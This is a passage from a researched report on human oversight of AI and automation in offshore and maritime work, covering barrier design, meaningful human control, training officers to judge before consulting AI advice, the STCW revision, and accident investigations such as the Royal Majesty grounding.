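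An independent automatic function with a factor of 100 would reduce the frequency to once in 1,000 years. Adding the human barrier would reduce it to once in 10,000 years, provided the two never fail for the same reason. The human barrier's factor of 10 is a cautious convention and does not measure how often operators succeed, which varies a good deal with the fault and the time available.

Automatic shutdown works best when a few measurements define the safe range and stopping is safe. A vessel on dynamic positioning would drift if it switched off its thrusters, so it needs a second, independent control function, and a person may have to decide when to use it. In other operations, a single measurement may not reveal the problem, but companies can still limit the harm, for instance by keeping people out of the area under a crane. Markussen and colleagues recommend that the industry explore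 automatic detection of unsafe conditions caused by AI.

They also point out that the strict software standards apply to safety functions but not to ordinary control systems, and that advisory and planning systems have few established standards. The industry is therefore most likely to introduce AI where the requirements are lighter. This is reasonable if independent barriers can catch the AI's mistakes, but much less reasonable if the person receiving its advice is the only safeguard against an accident.

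### Designing and qualifying the system

Markussen and colleagues expect human oversight to remain essential for the foreseeable future, so they want companies to design for it from the start. In human-centred design, developers study where and how people will use a system, specify what those people need, build a version and test it with them, repeating these steps until the design works. The process should show whether an operator can do the job before the company relies on it.

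The right display depends on how much time the operator has. During a fast operation, the display may show only a few essential values and a short recommendation, while a planner with more time can use much more detail. Markussen and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which gives the reasons for the AI's output, from transparency, which shows what the system is doing now and what it will do next. They also want the system to warn users when its information may be unreliable. But it can warn only about problems it can detect, so good design does not replace independent detection.

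Before using new technology offshore, a company must qualify it, which means setting criteria for its development, testing and use, and showing that the technology meets them under realistic conditions. Lootz and colleagues report that many models score 70, 80 or 90 percent for accuracy in testing. Such a score isn't enough to show whether a model is safe, because a wrong prediction may be harmless in one operation and fatal in another. Markussen and colleagues therefore want companies to qualify the AI as part of the whole system, including its users and barriers. A company that does this might find that a shutdown that operators now start by hand needs automatic activation and extra sensors.

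Testing can't cover every combination of inputs. The usual way to check an update is regression testing, which means running old tests again and comparing the results. This is undermined when an AI system gives different answers to the same input, as some do. A model that passes may still become less accurate as equipment ages or working methods change. Markussen and colleagues recommend checking models periodically and retraining them when performance falls. Lootz and colleagues found that contracts or working arrangements sometimes left it unclear whether the supplier or the user was responsible for this work.

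### Meaningful human control

Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, bring these requirements together under the idea of meaningful human control, a term that comes from debates about autonomous weapons. They define it as the ability of a system, including its people, technology and organisation, "to be controlled by humans to avoid accidents", within the limits of what humans can do. By accidents they mean those that affect health, safety, security or the environment.

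They contrast it with human oversight in the European Union's AI Act, which they read as a requirement to design high-risk AI so that people can monitor it and intervene. A control room with a qualified operator and a stop button would fail Johnsen and Park's test if the operator got 40 alarms at once, or had 20 seconds to understand a problem that takes several minutes, even though the room might seem to meet the Act's requirement. They prefer their term because it covers the whole arrangement that keeps people in control, including staffing, alarms and the time available. The difference is partly wording, since a strict regulator could demand all of this as part of oversight.

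Johnsen and Park suggest that operators typically need two to ten minutes to understand an unexpected situation and act. The ten-minute figure comes from an alarm guideline, under which an operator can handle six high-priority alarms an hour, or one every ten minutes. The two-minute figure comes from US Airways Flight 1549, whose experienced pilots took that long to decide what to do after hitting birds and losing all engine power. A workload guideline and a single emergency can't establish a universal limit, but a plan that gives an ordinary operator 30 seconds to respond should need very strong evidence.

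Their approach covers design, daily operation and learning from accidents. For design, they use the hierarchy of controls, which ranks safety measures by how well they work. Removing a hazard comes first, then replacing it with something safer, then engineering measures such as alarms. Procedures and training rank below these, and protective equipment comes last. An instruction to stay alert is therefore near the bottom. In daily operation, managers need to watch for tiredness, boredom and unclear responsibilities. After an accident, investigators should treat "human error" as the start of the inquiry and ask why the operator's actions made sense at the time.

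Meaningful human control may be impossible in some systems. In *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk*, Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), who work for the Norwegian energy company Equinor, criticise approaches that treat the operator as the ultimate barrier and assume that oversight and meaningful control are feasible. The concept of meaningful human control is therefore most useful if a company is willing to conclude that a proposed system does not allow such control, and to change or reject the system.

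### What people still contribute

People recover from many abnormal situations, including some that no designer planned for, although the critics' argument can make operators look like a weak component that engineers should remove. It is easy to underestimate what operators do because accident statistics count the times when a person failed to prevent an accident, while a correction on an ordinary watch may leave no record. When Flight 1549 lost all engine power, its crew glided the aircraft to a landing on the Hudson River. But the pilots had long experience and a well-designed cockpit, and they could hardly overlook the engine failure. Their success is weak evidence of how well people notice a plausible but wrong prediction.

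Automatic safeguards also fail. Johnsen and Park cite the cruise ship *Viking Sky* and the supply vessel *Sjøborg*, whose systems cut propulsion or power in dangerous conditions after crews did not understand or resolve the alarms. A shutdown that protects an engine can endanger the ship. Bainbridge asked who would notice if the alarm system itself stopped working. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue that the field's own remedies of training, procedures, design and automation can each make a problem worse.

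These examples are good reasons to test automatic barriers and let people override them, but they don't make human monitoring a better safeguard against mistakes that people rarely notice. Ringstad and colleagues suggest a more useful approach, using AI to strengthen existing barriers, for example by spotting a deteriorating safety system or helping control-room operators diagnose a problem during a flood of alarms. But if operators come to depend on the tool, it can weaken the same barrier.

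Equinor's position shows that the two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Jan Tore Ludvigsen, its head of organisational safety and human factors and one of Ringstad's co-authors, says in Havtil's *AI on human terms* that critical thinking and human control are crucial to success. He also says that people are bad at monitoring because they get bored easily. He objects when technology companies call a product safe on the condition that someone watches it, because this shifts responsibility to the user. Equinor dropped an AI assistant for control rooms after simulator tests with its operators showed that the assistant's decisions weren't reliable enough. Human judgement was a strong safeguard here because Equinor used it before installation, when the operators had time to find the faults and the company could still reject the assistant.

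Ludvigsen wants to keep machine learning out of control systems until companies can show it is reliable and that people can retain control. Even then, operators will have to handle faults that no designer foresaw. Bainbridge recommended that they run the process by hand briefly in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. Because nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she wanted simulator practice to teach general problem-solving rather than set responses to particular faults. She thought the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, might require the greatest investment in training.

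## The case for training crews to judge first and consult AI second

Many seafarers and instructors think that AI advice is useful only to someone who could judge the situation without it. An officer who has already worked out that a ship will pass too close can check that judgment against the software, but one who hasn't assessed the traffic can only accept what the screen shows. These seafarers and instructors want crews to practise making their own assessment before they look at the advice.

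Advocates of judging first worry most about junior officers. Like the later generations of plant operators in Bainbridge's account, officers who have always had the software may never learn to judge situations for themselves. In *A Bridge Crew's AI Alert Must Become a Judgment Drill*, Tsipursky describes two habits the same tool can produce. Some officers get quicker at checking evidence, while others learn to recognise the system's conclusions and lose practice in working out how it reached them. On a routine voyage, both groups make the same decisions, so their captain may not be able to tell them apart.

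### How officers and engineers learn to judge

Much of this learning happens during work that looks dull enough to automate. Baird Maritime's column *Where will increasing automation take the towing industry?* describes a proposal for autonomous tugs that would steam to each job while the crew slept, so that the crew arrived rested. But on the way down the harbour, a tug master is taking in the wind, the tide and the traffic, such as a barge under tow that will need to cross the channel in half an hour. A good master explains all this to the trainees on board. If the trainees are asleep, they have to learn it in a simulator, and the writer doubts that the technology's designers know everything a tug master notices.

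Morgan describes engine-room engineers who may get dozens of alarms in a watch, many of them repetitive or unimportant, and who learn to filter them out. He expects younger seafarers to adapt to the software more easily but to have less hands-on experience to weigh against its recommendations. He wants companies to keep some traditional watchkeeping, with engineers spending time beside the machines even on highly automated ships.

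The Greek opinion column *Η ναυτοσύνη δεν μπαίνει σε αλγόριθμο* ("Seamanship doesn't fit into an algorithm"), published by Reporter.gr, raises the same concern about staff ashore. It describes how a young superintendent learns to connect monitoring system readings with what people see and hear in the engine room. The writer thinks that if companies give young staff less contact with experienced colleagues because the system already provides the answer, they will weaken the judgement they need to check AI.

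These opinions come from people with long experience or close knowledge of the industry, but none of them measured a loss of skill. Supporters of AI navigation, according to The Maritime Executive, see it as a training aid as well as a watchkeeping tool, and that view is reasonable. A junior officer who assesses each encounter and then compares the result with the software's gets more feedback than any master has time to give. An officer who looks at the software's answer first has no independent assessment to compare with it. Whether the tool builds or erodes skill may therefore depend a good deal on whether officers make their own judgment before consulting it.

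### What two surveys found

*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) reports an online survey of seafarers about an AI assistant for avoiding collisions, run by researchers at the University of Antwerp and the Antwerp Maritime Academy. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it. About half of those 66 were captains or officers of the watch, and the rest included pilots and students.

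Participants imagined they were the master of a ship and the officer of the watch had called them late to an unclear situation. They looked at still images of the ECDIS and AIS displays and wrote down what they noticed, what concerned them and what they would do. They then saw the images again with the assistant's decision and scores showing how much speed and rudder had influenced it. The survey therefore used the order that supporters of judging first recommend. One scenario was a clear encounter under the COLREGs, and the other was more ambiguous, with four other vessels, a fishing boat and a buoy close by.

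After each scenario, participants rated statements about the assistant from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The median rating was 2 for negative statements, such as that the assistant was deceptive, and 3 for positive ones, so participants neither distrusted the assistant nor strongly endorsed it. Their trust did not differ significantly between the scenarios.

Jirak and colleagues also found no significant difference in trust by age or sea experience, but this is weak evidence that no difference exists. Each of the five age groups had only 10 to 19 people, and the difference between age groups in the ambiguous scenario was close to significant (p = 0.062, against the usual threshold of 0.05). Only 12 participants reported a year or less at sea, so the survey provides little evidence about the junior officers central to this argument.

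The assistant never made a mistake in the scenarios, but participants raised the problem of lost skill unprompted in their open answers. One feared that "the OOW [officer of the watch] would stop thinking by himself", and another wrote that junior officers would no longer learn to judge traffic on their own. Others mentioned failed sensors and false or jammed satellite signals. But one participant thought the assistant would give young officers confidence in making the safest decision, and another thought the time saved would allow a deeper analysis of things the assistant could not know.

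Younger sailors also seem to share this concern. When Jirak and colleagues scored the tone of the comments on disadvantages, those from participants under 35 were negative on average, while those from participants over 54 were slightly positive. Tone is a crude measure, though, because a politely worded comment can describe a serious danger.

Most participants said that the assistant had not changed what they intended to do, but this does not show that they judged independently. The advice was always correct and participants' own assessments mostly matched the expected answers, so they had little reason to change, and someone who would follow any advice could have given the same reply. The still images also put nobody under time pressure, and Jirak and colleagues suggest using short videos or online demonstrations in future. Their survey is good evidence that seafarers who accept AI assistance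 also worry about overreliance, but it measured attitudes, and a person with that worry may still rely too much on AI during a busy night.

A larger survey from 2025 supports the same conclusion but is less closely tied to work on the bridge. The research firm Thetius conducted it with Marcura, collecting 130 responses and holding in-depth interviews. Offshore Energy's *Implementation reality vs. optimism* reports that 70 percent of respondents thought AI should recommend actions and humans should always make the final decision, while 66 percent were concerned that overreliance would erode human skills and judgement. Freight News's *Research shows resistance to AI adoption in maritime trade* describes the second concern as an erosion of human oversight. The difference matters because a company can still require human approval long after the people giving it have lost the skill to judge.

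The 70 percent figure supports the way Marcura presents its AI software. Its vice president of analytics, Janani Yagnamurthy, says the best AI works like a co-pilot and leaves the final decision to the professional. The 66 percent figure is less helpful to a company selling AI, although it could help one that promises to keep people in charge. The respondents were maritime professionals, but neither Offshore Energy nor Freight News gives their roles, and the examples come from chartering, the business of hiring ships, so the results do not show what watchkeeping officers think.

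Requiring a human to make the final decision also demands less than requiring that person to judge first. A planner who reads the software's recommendation, finds it plausible and clicks "approve" has made the final decision without forming an independent view. Few companies seem to be preparing their staff to do more. *Why 81% of Maritime Companies Are Piloting AI* (Yagnamurthy, 2025) reports that 23 percent of companies train staff to use AI. Yet a 2026 study by the same two firms, covered in The Maritime Executive, found that AI is already embedded in maritime work.

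### How the proposed training works

In the basic exercise, the instructor hides the AI display while the trainee looks outside, checks the radar and writes a short note on what the other vessel is doing, whether there is a risk of collision and what to do about it. The instructor then reveals the AI's advice. Trainees who see the advice first may look mainly for evidence that fits it. Once they know the answer, they may also believe they would have reached it anyway, but a written note makes that harder.

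Judging first and consulting AI second suits training and decisions that allow some time, such as approving a maintenance job or a voyage plan. Ignoring a collision warning at sea in order to practise would be foolish. If the alarm sounds before the officer has made a judgement, the officer should look at once and check the alarm against the other instruments.

Instructors can also have the assistant give wrong advice or none. The trainee practises avoiding commission errors when the assistant recommends a turn towards a boat it has not detected, and omission errors when it gives no alert about a plainly visible vessel. Crews need both exercises, because someone who has learned to question alerts may still assume that the water is clear when there are none.

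Failures are often partial, and a system that still half works can be harder to handle than one that has stopped. Traditional dynamic positioning courses often use predictable, stable scenarios, and Maersk Training (2025) recommends detailed simulation of degraded modes, in which the system has lost some of its functions or information. It also recommends drills in which the automation fails, and teaching operators about automation bias. An operator who has practised only for complete failures may wait too long to take over from a system that is slowly getting worse.

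Finally, trainees rehearse challenging an alert aloud. A third officer may notice that the assistant is wrong but hesitate to say so because the master trusts it or is asleep. Practising the words makes speaking up easier: "The assistant has this ship passing astern, but the bearing is steady. Please come to the bridge." Masters also need to practise responding to these calls, since a junior officer scolded for one false alarm may not call again.

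Tsipursky distinguishes this training from ordinary software familiarisation, which teaches cadets the interface, such as where to find an alert on the screen. Cadets who can explain why a plausible alert might be incomplete have learned a skill they can also use with other products.

### A bridge drill from contact to debrief

Tsipursky outlines an exercise in which an assistant gives a reassuring summary and the instructor supplies a conflicting observation. The following example adds made-up numbers to that outline.

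A cadet is officer of the watch on a simulated night passage, steering north at 12 knots. Another ship's lights appear eight nautical miles away on the starboard bow, at a compass bearing of 045 degrees. The other ship is heading west at 12 knots, so the two will collide in about 28 minutes if neither acts. With the AI display hidden, the cadet takes the bearing, finds the ship on radar and writes: "Crossing from starboard. We must give way. Risk of collision unless the bearing changes." Under the COLREGs, a power-driven vessel normally keeps clear of another crossing from its starboard side, and a steady compass bearing on an approaching vessel means there is a risk of collision.

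The instructor has given the assistant a false speed of 9 knots for the other ship and now turns on the display. From that speed, the assistant correctly calculates that the other ship would cross astern and pass 1.1 miles away. It labels the contact as routine because the company's limit in this exercise is one mile.

The instructor asks the cadet four questions, which follow Tsipursky's outline:

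- What does the summary claim? It predicts a passing distance of 1.1 miles, which is a narrower claim than "safe".
- Which observations would confirm or contradict it? At 9 knots, the bearing would change from 045 to 047 degrees after six minutes and to 050 after 12. On a collision course it would stay at 045. A change of two degrees is easy to miss, so the cadet should keep taking bearings and compare the assistant's speed with the one measured by radar.
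- What remains unknown? The cadet doesn't know where the assistant got the speed, or whether the other ship is about to turn.
- When should the master hear about it? A good answer is "now", because the evidence conflicts. A cadet who waits to find out which source is right may call too late.

After 12 minutes the bearing is still 045 degrees and the range is down to 4.6 miles. The cadet has called the master and must decide how far to turn to starboard. The table gives the passing distance for each size of turn, assuming that the ship turns instantly and the other ship holds its course and speed.

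| Turn to starboard | Assistant wrong (other ship at 12 knots) | Assistant right (other ship at 9 knots) |
|---|---|---|
| No turn | 0 miles | 1.1 miles |
| 20 degrees | 0.8 miles | less than 0.1 miles |
| 60 degrees | 2.3 miles | 2.0 miles |

A cadet who half believes the assistant may compromise on a small turn. If the assistant was right, that turn changes a pass of more than a mile into a near-collision. The large turn is safe whichever source is wrong, so the cadet can make it without knowing which one is. The COLREGs also call for a change of course big enough for the other ship to notice.

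In the debrief, the instructor reveals the false speed and compares the cadet's written assessment with the final decision. They discuss when the cadet first doubted the label and whether anyone else on the bridge heard about it. The instructor then runs the exercise again with the other ship actually doing 9 knots, so the assistant is right. Without such runs, trainees may learn that the assistant is always wrong in drills. Tsipursky wants qualified mariners to check that the scenario is realistic and to decide when a trainee should call the master.

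The written assessments also let an instructor measure calibrated reliance over many exercises:

overreliance rate = right assessments dropped for wrong advice ÷ all cases with a right assessment and wrong advice

underreliance rate = wrong assessments kept against right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong assessment and right advice

Suppose a trainee completes 40 exercises, and the advice is wrong in 10 of them. The trainee's first assessment is right in eight of those 10, but the trainee abandons it twice, an overreliance rate of 25 percent. In the other 30, where the advice is right, the trainee starts with a wrong assessment six times and keeps it three times, an underreliance rate of 50 percent. This trainee needs more help accepting correct advice than rejecting wrong advice. An instructor who saw only the final decisions could not tell whether wrong advice had misled the trainee or merely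 agreed with an existing mistake. Jirak and colleagues collected first assessments in the same way, and could have measured behaviour as well as attitudes if they had mixed some wrong advice with the right advice.

### How strong the case for this training is

The reasoning behind these drills is sound, but their supporters report few results. Maersk Training gives no data on whether its recommendations reduce mistakes, and as a training company it benefits if owners buy more courses. Tsipursky calls his exercise hypothetical.

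Accident data give some indirect support. The Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners, reviewed 471 maritime casualties from 2005 to 2025 with support from Lloyd's Register Foundation. In The Maritime Executive's *Seafarer Experience Must Shape Maritime Technology*, the institute reports that technology-related casualties more commonly involved people misusing, misunderstanding or ignoring a system than hardware failure. It says realistic training and familiarisation with the particular ship's equipment are important for adopting technology safely.

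The same review suggests that training alone would not be enough. It found failures of safety management in 89 percent of the 35 casualties directly caused by technology, and inadequate resourcing in 77 percent. An officer who has learned to challenge an alert still needs enough time on watch to do it. But the figures include no comparison with ships that had no accident, some of which may be just as badly managed. The cases also go back to 2005, so many must involve older equipment.

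A convincing test would randomly assign officers to ordinary familiarisation or to drills in which the AI sometimes gives wrong advice. Researchers would then give both groups an unexpected error some months later, preferably after a long run of correct advice. The delay matters because the habit of checking could fade at sea. An officer who meets wrong advice in one simulator exercise out of four will look for it, but may get hundreds of correct recommendations at sea before the next mistake.

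Skills such as taking a series of bearings or comparing radar with AIS should transfer fairly well from simulator to ship because they work the same way on a real bridge, especially if the simulator has the same equipment. Alertness is less likely to transfer. In a briefing paper described by Sea and Job, the Maritime Professional Council warns that simulators can't reproduce accumulated fatigue or the pressure of real accountability, and that too much simulator time may make new officers overconfident. Short drills on board would help, using recorded encounters or a training mode that nobody could confuse with the live display.

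### What the STCW revision proposes

The International Convention on Standards of Training, Certification and Watchkeeping for Seafarers (STCW) sets the minimum that officers must learn worldwide. IMO began a comprehensive review of it in 2024. IMO's *Comprehensive review of the STCW Convention and Code* lists digitisation, automation and emerging technologies among the reasons for the review and identifies more than 400 gaps in the current text.

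Several of the gaps bear on judging AI advice, even where the wording is more general. IMO's *Template and additional information for the submission of proposals for phase 2* (2025) includes data science skills for senior deck officers and for engineers, and awareness that someone may be jamming or faking satellite signals. It also includes fault-finding in modern engine-room systems, and new competences in situation awareness and decision-making. Another entry would require senior officers to learn to mentor junior ones, which is close to what the Greek columnist wants. The entries sometimes conflict, as when one would delete celestial navigation from the deck officers' tables and another would only adjust how colleges teach it. A sextant is slow and most officers seldom need one, but it gives a position without satellites.

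A working group discussed 154 proposals for the deck and engine chapters in early 2026. The Nautical Institute's *IMO STCW Review* (2026) lists the main provisional results, which include training on mental health, harassment, ballast water systems and cyber security. The list has no requirement on using or questioning AI.

Under a proposal in a Council of the EU document, cadets could replace up to three months of the sea service they need for their first certificate with simulator training ashore. According to the proposal, simulators can teach situations that cadets rarely meet at sea. Wrong AI advice is a good example, because nobody could safely give false information to an officer navigating a real ship.

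Opponents think the industry may use simulators to reduce sea time rather than improve training. The Maritime Professional Council sees no convincing evidence that officers can serve less time at sea without reducing safety. The Nautilus Federation's *Tales from the international training review* accepts that simulators can give trainees experience they would not get on a routine voyage, but objects to counting simulator hours as sea time simply because cadets struggle to find places on ships. Schuler (2026), in *IMO Sounds Alarm Over Shortage of Training Berths for Future Seafarers*, reports that IMO has asked shipping companies to provide more training places to address the shortage.

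Cadets need experience both at sea and in simulators to judge AI advice. They learn mostly at sea what normal traffic and healthy machinery look like, but they can safely practise with false advice only in a simulator. So whether the exchange helps will depend on what they do in those three months. IMO has not yet decided which simulators will qualify or how many hours will replace a month at sea. It could still require exercises with wrong or missing advice when the review resumes in spring 2027.

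Related IMO work leaves the same gap for now. A separate paper from the Council of the EU proposes performance standards for AI in navigation equipment, which would cover the equipment but not the training of its users. Before the MASS Code for autonomous ships was adopted, DNV's *IMO Sub-committee on human element, training and watchkeeping (HTW11)* reported that the code would contain only high-level training provisions, with details to follow.

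The Nautical Institute expects IMO to adopt the STCW amendments in late 2030. Until then, whether crews are trained to judge before consulting AI will depend largely on individual colleges, shipowners and national authorities.

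## What accident investigations show about reliance on automation

Accident investigations give the closest view of what officers do when automation is wrong on a real ship. Investigators can reconstruct the last hours of a voyage from recordings, damaged equipment and interviews, and explain why a screen looked normal or an alarm didn't sound, but they can't tell how often the same thing happens on ships that arrive safely. The accidents below involve conventional automation, such as satellite positioning, autopilots and electronic charts, so they are only indirect evidence about AI. But an AI assistant would take its data from many of the same instruments, and officers could rely on it in much the same way.

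### How the Royal Majesty lost its position

The passenger ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, late on 10 June 1995, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people on board were hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. In *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the error to the first hours of the voyage.

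The ship had left Bermuda for Boston at noon the day before, after the navigator tested the equipment and found everything working. Within an hour, the cable to the GPS antenna began to separate from its connector. The cable ran unprotected across the roof of the bridge, where crew members sometimes walked, but the NTSB could not establish what had damaged it. The signal dropped out, returned briefly, and then failed permanently at about 13:12.

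Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, its speed and its heading. The estimate did not account for the wind and sea, which were pushing the ship west-southwest. An error of 17 miles over 33 hours is a drift of about half a knot, too slow for anyone on board to feel.

The receiver signaled the change to dead reckoning by chirping for one second, showing the letters SOL and DR on a small screen, marking its data as invalid, and closing a switch that could have set off a loud external alarm. But the receiver was in the chart room, behind the main console, so the officers probably didn't hear the chirp, and the installer had not connected an alarm to the switch. The autopilot came from a different manufacturer and did not read the invalid marker. The autopilot's designers expected a GPS receiver without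 satellites to send blank data or stop sending, while the receiver's designers expected any connected device to check the marker. The industry's data standard included no agreed way to report that a receiver was using dead reckoning.

The autopilot also had a check of its own. It calculated a separate dead-reckoning position and sounded an alarm under this condition:

distance between GPS position and autopilot's own estimate > 200 metres

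An alarm that compares two positions works when they come from different sources. After the cable failed, both positions came from the same compass and speed log, so they stayed almost identical however far the ship drifted. One fault had disabled both the navigation system and the alarm that supervised it. The off-track alarm could not detect the drift either, because the autopilot kept the false position on the planned track. The map on the radar screen therefore showed the ship where it was meant to be.

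### Why the crew did not find the error

The ship also carried Loran-C, a radio navigation system that used transmitters on land. It showed the correct position at the grounding site, and the NTSB found no sign that it had failed earlier. Growing at half a knot, the gap between the two systems' positions would have reached two miles after about four hours. The navigator expected a difference of no more than a mile near Bermuda, and much less near the US coast.

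The chief officer testified that he compared the systems at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found them about a mile apart, when the gap should have been around 14 miles. His testimony is hard to reconcile with a working Loran-C, and the NTSB concluded that the officers had not been deliberately cross-checking.

The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the master required, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart always matched the screen. An auditor would have seen regular checks on the chart, but none of them could have revealed the fault. A printer at the back of the bridge logged courses of 197 and 000 degrees for almost the whole voyage, while the ship steered about 336. The NTSB used this record to determine when the failure occurred.

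The depth sounder could have warned the crew without requiring them to compare readings. Its alarm was normally set to sound with less than three metres of water under the keel, but it was still at zero, the harbour setting. The NTSB thought the alarm, at its usual setting, might have alerted the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

On the last evening, a coincidence made the false position seem correct. At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the right one. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye, and he thought he did not need to because the GPS showed the ship on track. When the master asked, he said the ship had passed the buoy.

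The second officer took over at 20:00. Lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, which were on radio towers that ships in the traffic lanes can't normally see. He acknowledged both reports but took no action. He never saw the next buoy but told the master he had, later explaining that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Soon after 22:10 a lookout reported blue and white water straight ahead, and again the officer did not act. Ten minutes later the ship swerved. The master ran to the bridge, switched on the second radar and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away, but the ship grounded before the helmsman could turn.

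The crew first made an omission error, missing the fault because no loud alarm sounded. In the last two hours, the second officer gave less weight to contrary evidence from his lookouts than to the display, a clear case of automation bias. The NTSB wrote that the officers were, in effect, "sailing the map display".

The officers had reasons to trust the navigation system, which had been accurate for more than three years. When GPS reception had failed before, the radar map had jumped about and the position alarm had usually sounded, so they had learned to expect an alarm with any fault. The NTSB describes this as a reversal of primary and backup, because the crew waited for the alarm when the letters on the receiver were the primary sign of trouble. All the officers knew what the letters meant, but none noticed them during the voyage.

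Besides overreliance, the NTSB blamed poor training, deficiencies in the system's design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on what he was told. The second officer had joined the ship on 1 May and stood watches alone after three weeks of on-the-job training. The shipping company had not bought the manufacturer's course. The NTSB thought the ship might have avoided the grounding if the autopilot had compared GPS with Loran-C and sounded an alarm when they disagreed. Because that remedy would not have required more watchful officers, the case supports the critics of human monitoring. It also supports the advocates of training, because any officer who compared the two receivers and believed what he saw could have found the error. The second officer's false report to the master would have been dangerous with any equipment.

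The manufacturer had warned in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly. It suggested automating the supervision too in the next stage of development.

### Groundings in which the ship followed its electronic chart

An electronic chart system (ECDIS) can show a ship's correct position on an unsafe route. The bulk carrier *Muros* grounded on Haisborough Sand, eight miles off the Norfolk coast, early on 3 December 2016. It was following the passage plan on its ECDIS, according to Shipaxis' *Usage of ECDIS* (2017). The UK Marine Accident Investigation Branch found that the master had told the officer of the watch to revise the route but did not see or approve the result, which crossed the sandbank, according to the shipping news site gCaptain (2017). It also found that nobody checked the new route on the ECDIS at a suitable scale, and that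 the officer was probably not very alert.

MAIB found that the crew had "overlooked, disabled or ignored" safeguards meant to prevent a grounding. The crew relied on one output of the ECDIS, the ship's progress along the planned line, and did not use others that might have shown the line was unsafe. "Overreliance" is a fair term for this, but it describes only part of what went wrong. Neither a more accurate position nor a reminder that GPS can fail would have helped.

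The cargo ship *BBC Marmara* hit the Scottish island of Eilean Trodday at 03:32 on 25 July 2021. MAIB's *Grounding of general cargo vessel BBC Marmara* (2023) lists the removal of safeguards among the safety issues, including the lookout and the bridge watch alarm, which sounds if the officer on watch shows no sign of activity. Without these, a ship has less protection against an officer who falls asleep or leaves the bridge, whether or not anyone trusts the chart display too much. This makes the grounding harder to classify as overreliance on automation.

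### Why officers silence alarms and skip checks

After the *Muros* grounding, MAIB and its Danish counterpart, DMAIB, studied how officers use ECDIS on ordinary voyages. In *Application and usability of ECDIS* (2021), the heads of the two agencies wrote that investigations since 2008 had repeatedly found that watchkeepers used ECDIS differently from how its designers intended. They wanted to know whether this was true of the wider industry. According to MAIB, the researchers interviewed 155 users and observed voyages on 31 ships in European waters in 2018.

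DMAIB's *ECDIS application and usability* describes how alarms can become a hazard. In a buoyed channel with a pilot on board and good visibility, officers navigate largely by eye, but the number of ECDIS alerts tends to rise. Some alarms sound regardless of the officer's settings. Officers also had trouble setting the safety contour, the depth line that separates safe water from unsafe, because the charts often lacked a line at a useful depth. Complicated menus and company instructions that prescribed the settings made it even harder to adjust the alarms to the situation.

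The officers responded by disabling or silencing the alarms, or by accepting them without looking into the cause. DMAIB also cites a 2019 survey by the marine insurer Shipowners, in which 45 percent of respondents agreed that crews silenced alarms without investigating them. Among third officers, usually the most junior, 60 percent agreed.

DMAIB finds this understandable in a narrow channel but hard to explain on coastal and open-water passages, where alarms are fewer and a lone officer may not be looking at the screen. Perhaps nobody changes the settings back after leaving port, as on the *Royal Majesty*, where the depth alarm was still on its harbour setting.

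An officer who silences warnings without looking is rejecting the system's output, which is closer to underreliance than overreliance. The same officer may completely trust the position on the screen. A company that treats both as complacency will probably tell its crews to be more alert, when they need settings that suit the water they are in and fewer irrelevant alarms. Training can help where officers don't know the equipment. In *Maritime Safety Awareness Bulletin issue 14*, the Australian Maritime Safety Authority attributes 23 of 502 ship detentions to problems with ECDIS, all associated with officers who were unfamiliar with it.

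The study also explains why officers stop checking the position. GPS is usually right, the ECDIS warns them when the signal is lost, and a manual check seldom finds a discrepancy, so some officers see manual checks as counterproductive. Those who had experienced a chart error or a GPS failure without warning better understood the reason for checking. Plotting a position by hand on an ECDIS can also be awkward. A cruise ship master called doing it with a trackball "a bit of a headache" and wondered how such a complicated system could motivate anyone to try.

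The investigators recommend an easier check, which is to lay the radar picture over the electronic chart. Many systems can do this, and it lets an officer see at a glance whether the radar echo of a coastline matches the charted one. Some inspectors do not accept this method and still want to see plotted positions, but DMAIB thinks international rules should recognise it. An overlay reveals a false position only if the radar can detect a fixed object. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers had a map on their radar screen, but the range was set to six miles, so they could not see Nantucket. NTSB thought a 12-mile setting would have shown both the island and the mismatch.

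Some users also took the closest passing distance calculated from AIS at face value, even though it depends on data that the other ship transmits. A cruise ship officer told the researchers, "Probably everyone uses AIS more than they should." DMAIB thinks that the data's general accuracy reinforces this behaviour, and that users forget where the figures come from.

This evidence usefully supplements the accident reports because it comes from working crews who had not just had an accident. But officers may be more careful with an investigator on the bridge, and the interviews were not meant to measure how often they accept a wrong position. Users also described benefits, including confidence in fog and in tight spaces. *From Paper to Digital*, a later survey of 154 seafarers, found similarly mixed views. Most thought ECDIS made navigation safer, but there were concerns about poor training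 and inconsistent use of the safety contour.

### The recent collisions and the remark about monitoring

The often-quoted remark that people are poor monitors comes from the chief inspector's statement in MAIB's Annual Report 2024, published on 17 July 2025 (MAIB, 2025). IIMS, a professional body for marine surveyors, reproduces the passage in *UK MAIB Annual Report 2024 published*. The chief inspector writes that three collisions indicate a need to "radically rethink the role of human watchkeepers in the digital age" and, citing the ECDIS study, adds that people can be reluctant to use functions that would warn them. MAIB plans to look into this reluctance in future investigations, according to Nautilus Federation's *MAIB urges rethink on watchkeeping in 'the digital age' as collisions persist* (2025).

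This is the considered judgement of someone who sees many accidents, but MAIB was still investigating two of the three collisions when the report came out, so it does not rest on completed findings about all of them. The collisions were also rather different from the *Royal Majesty* accident.

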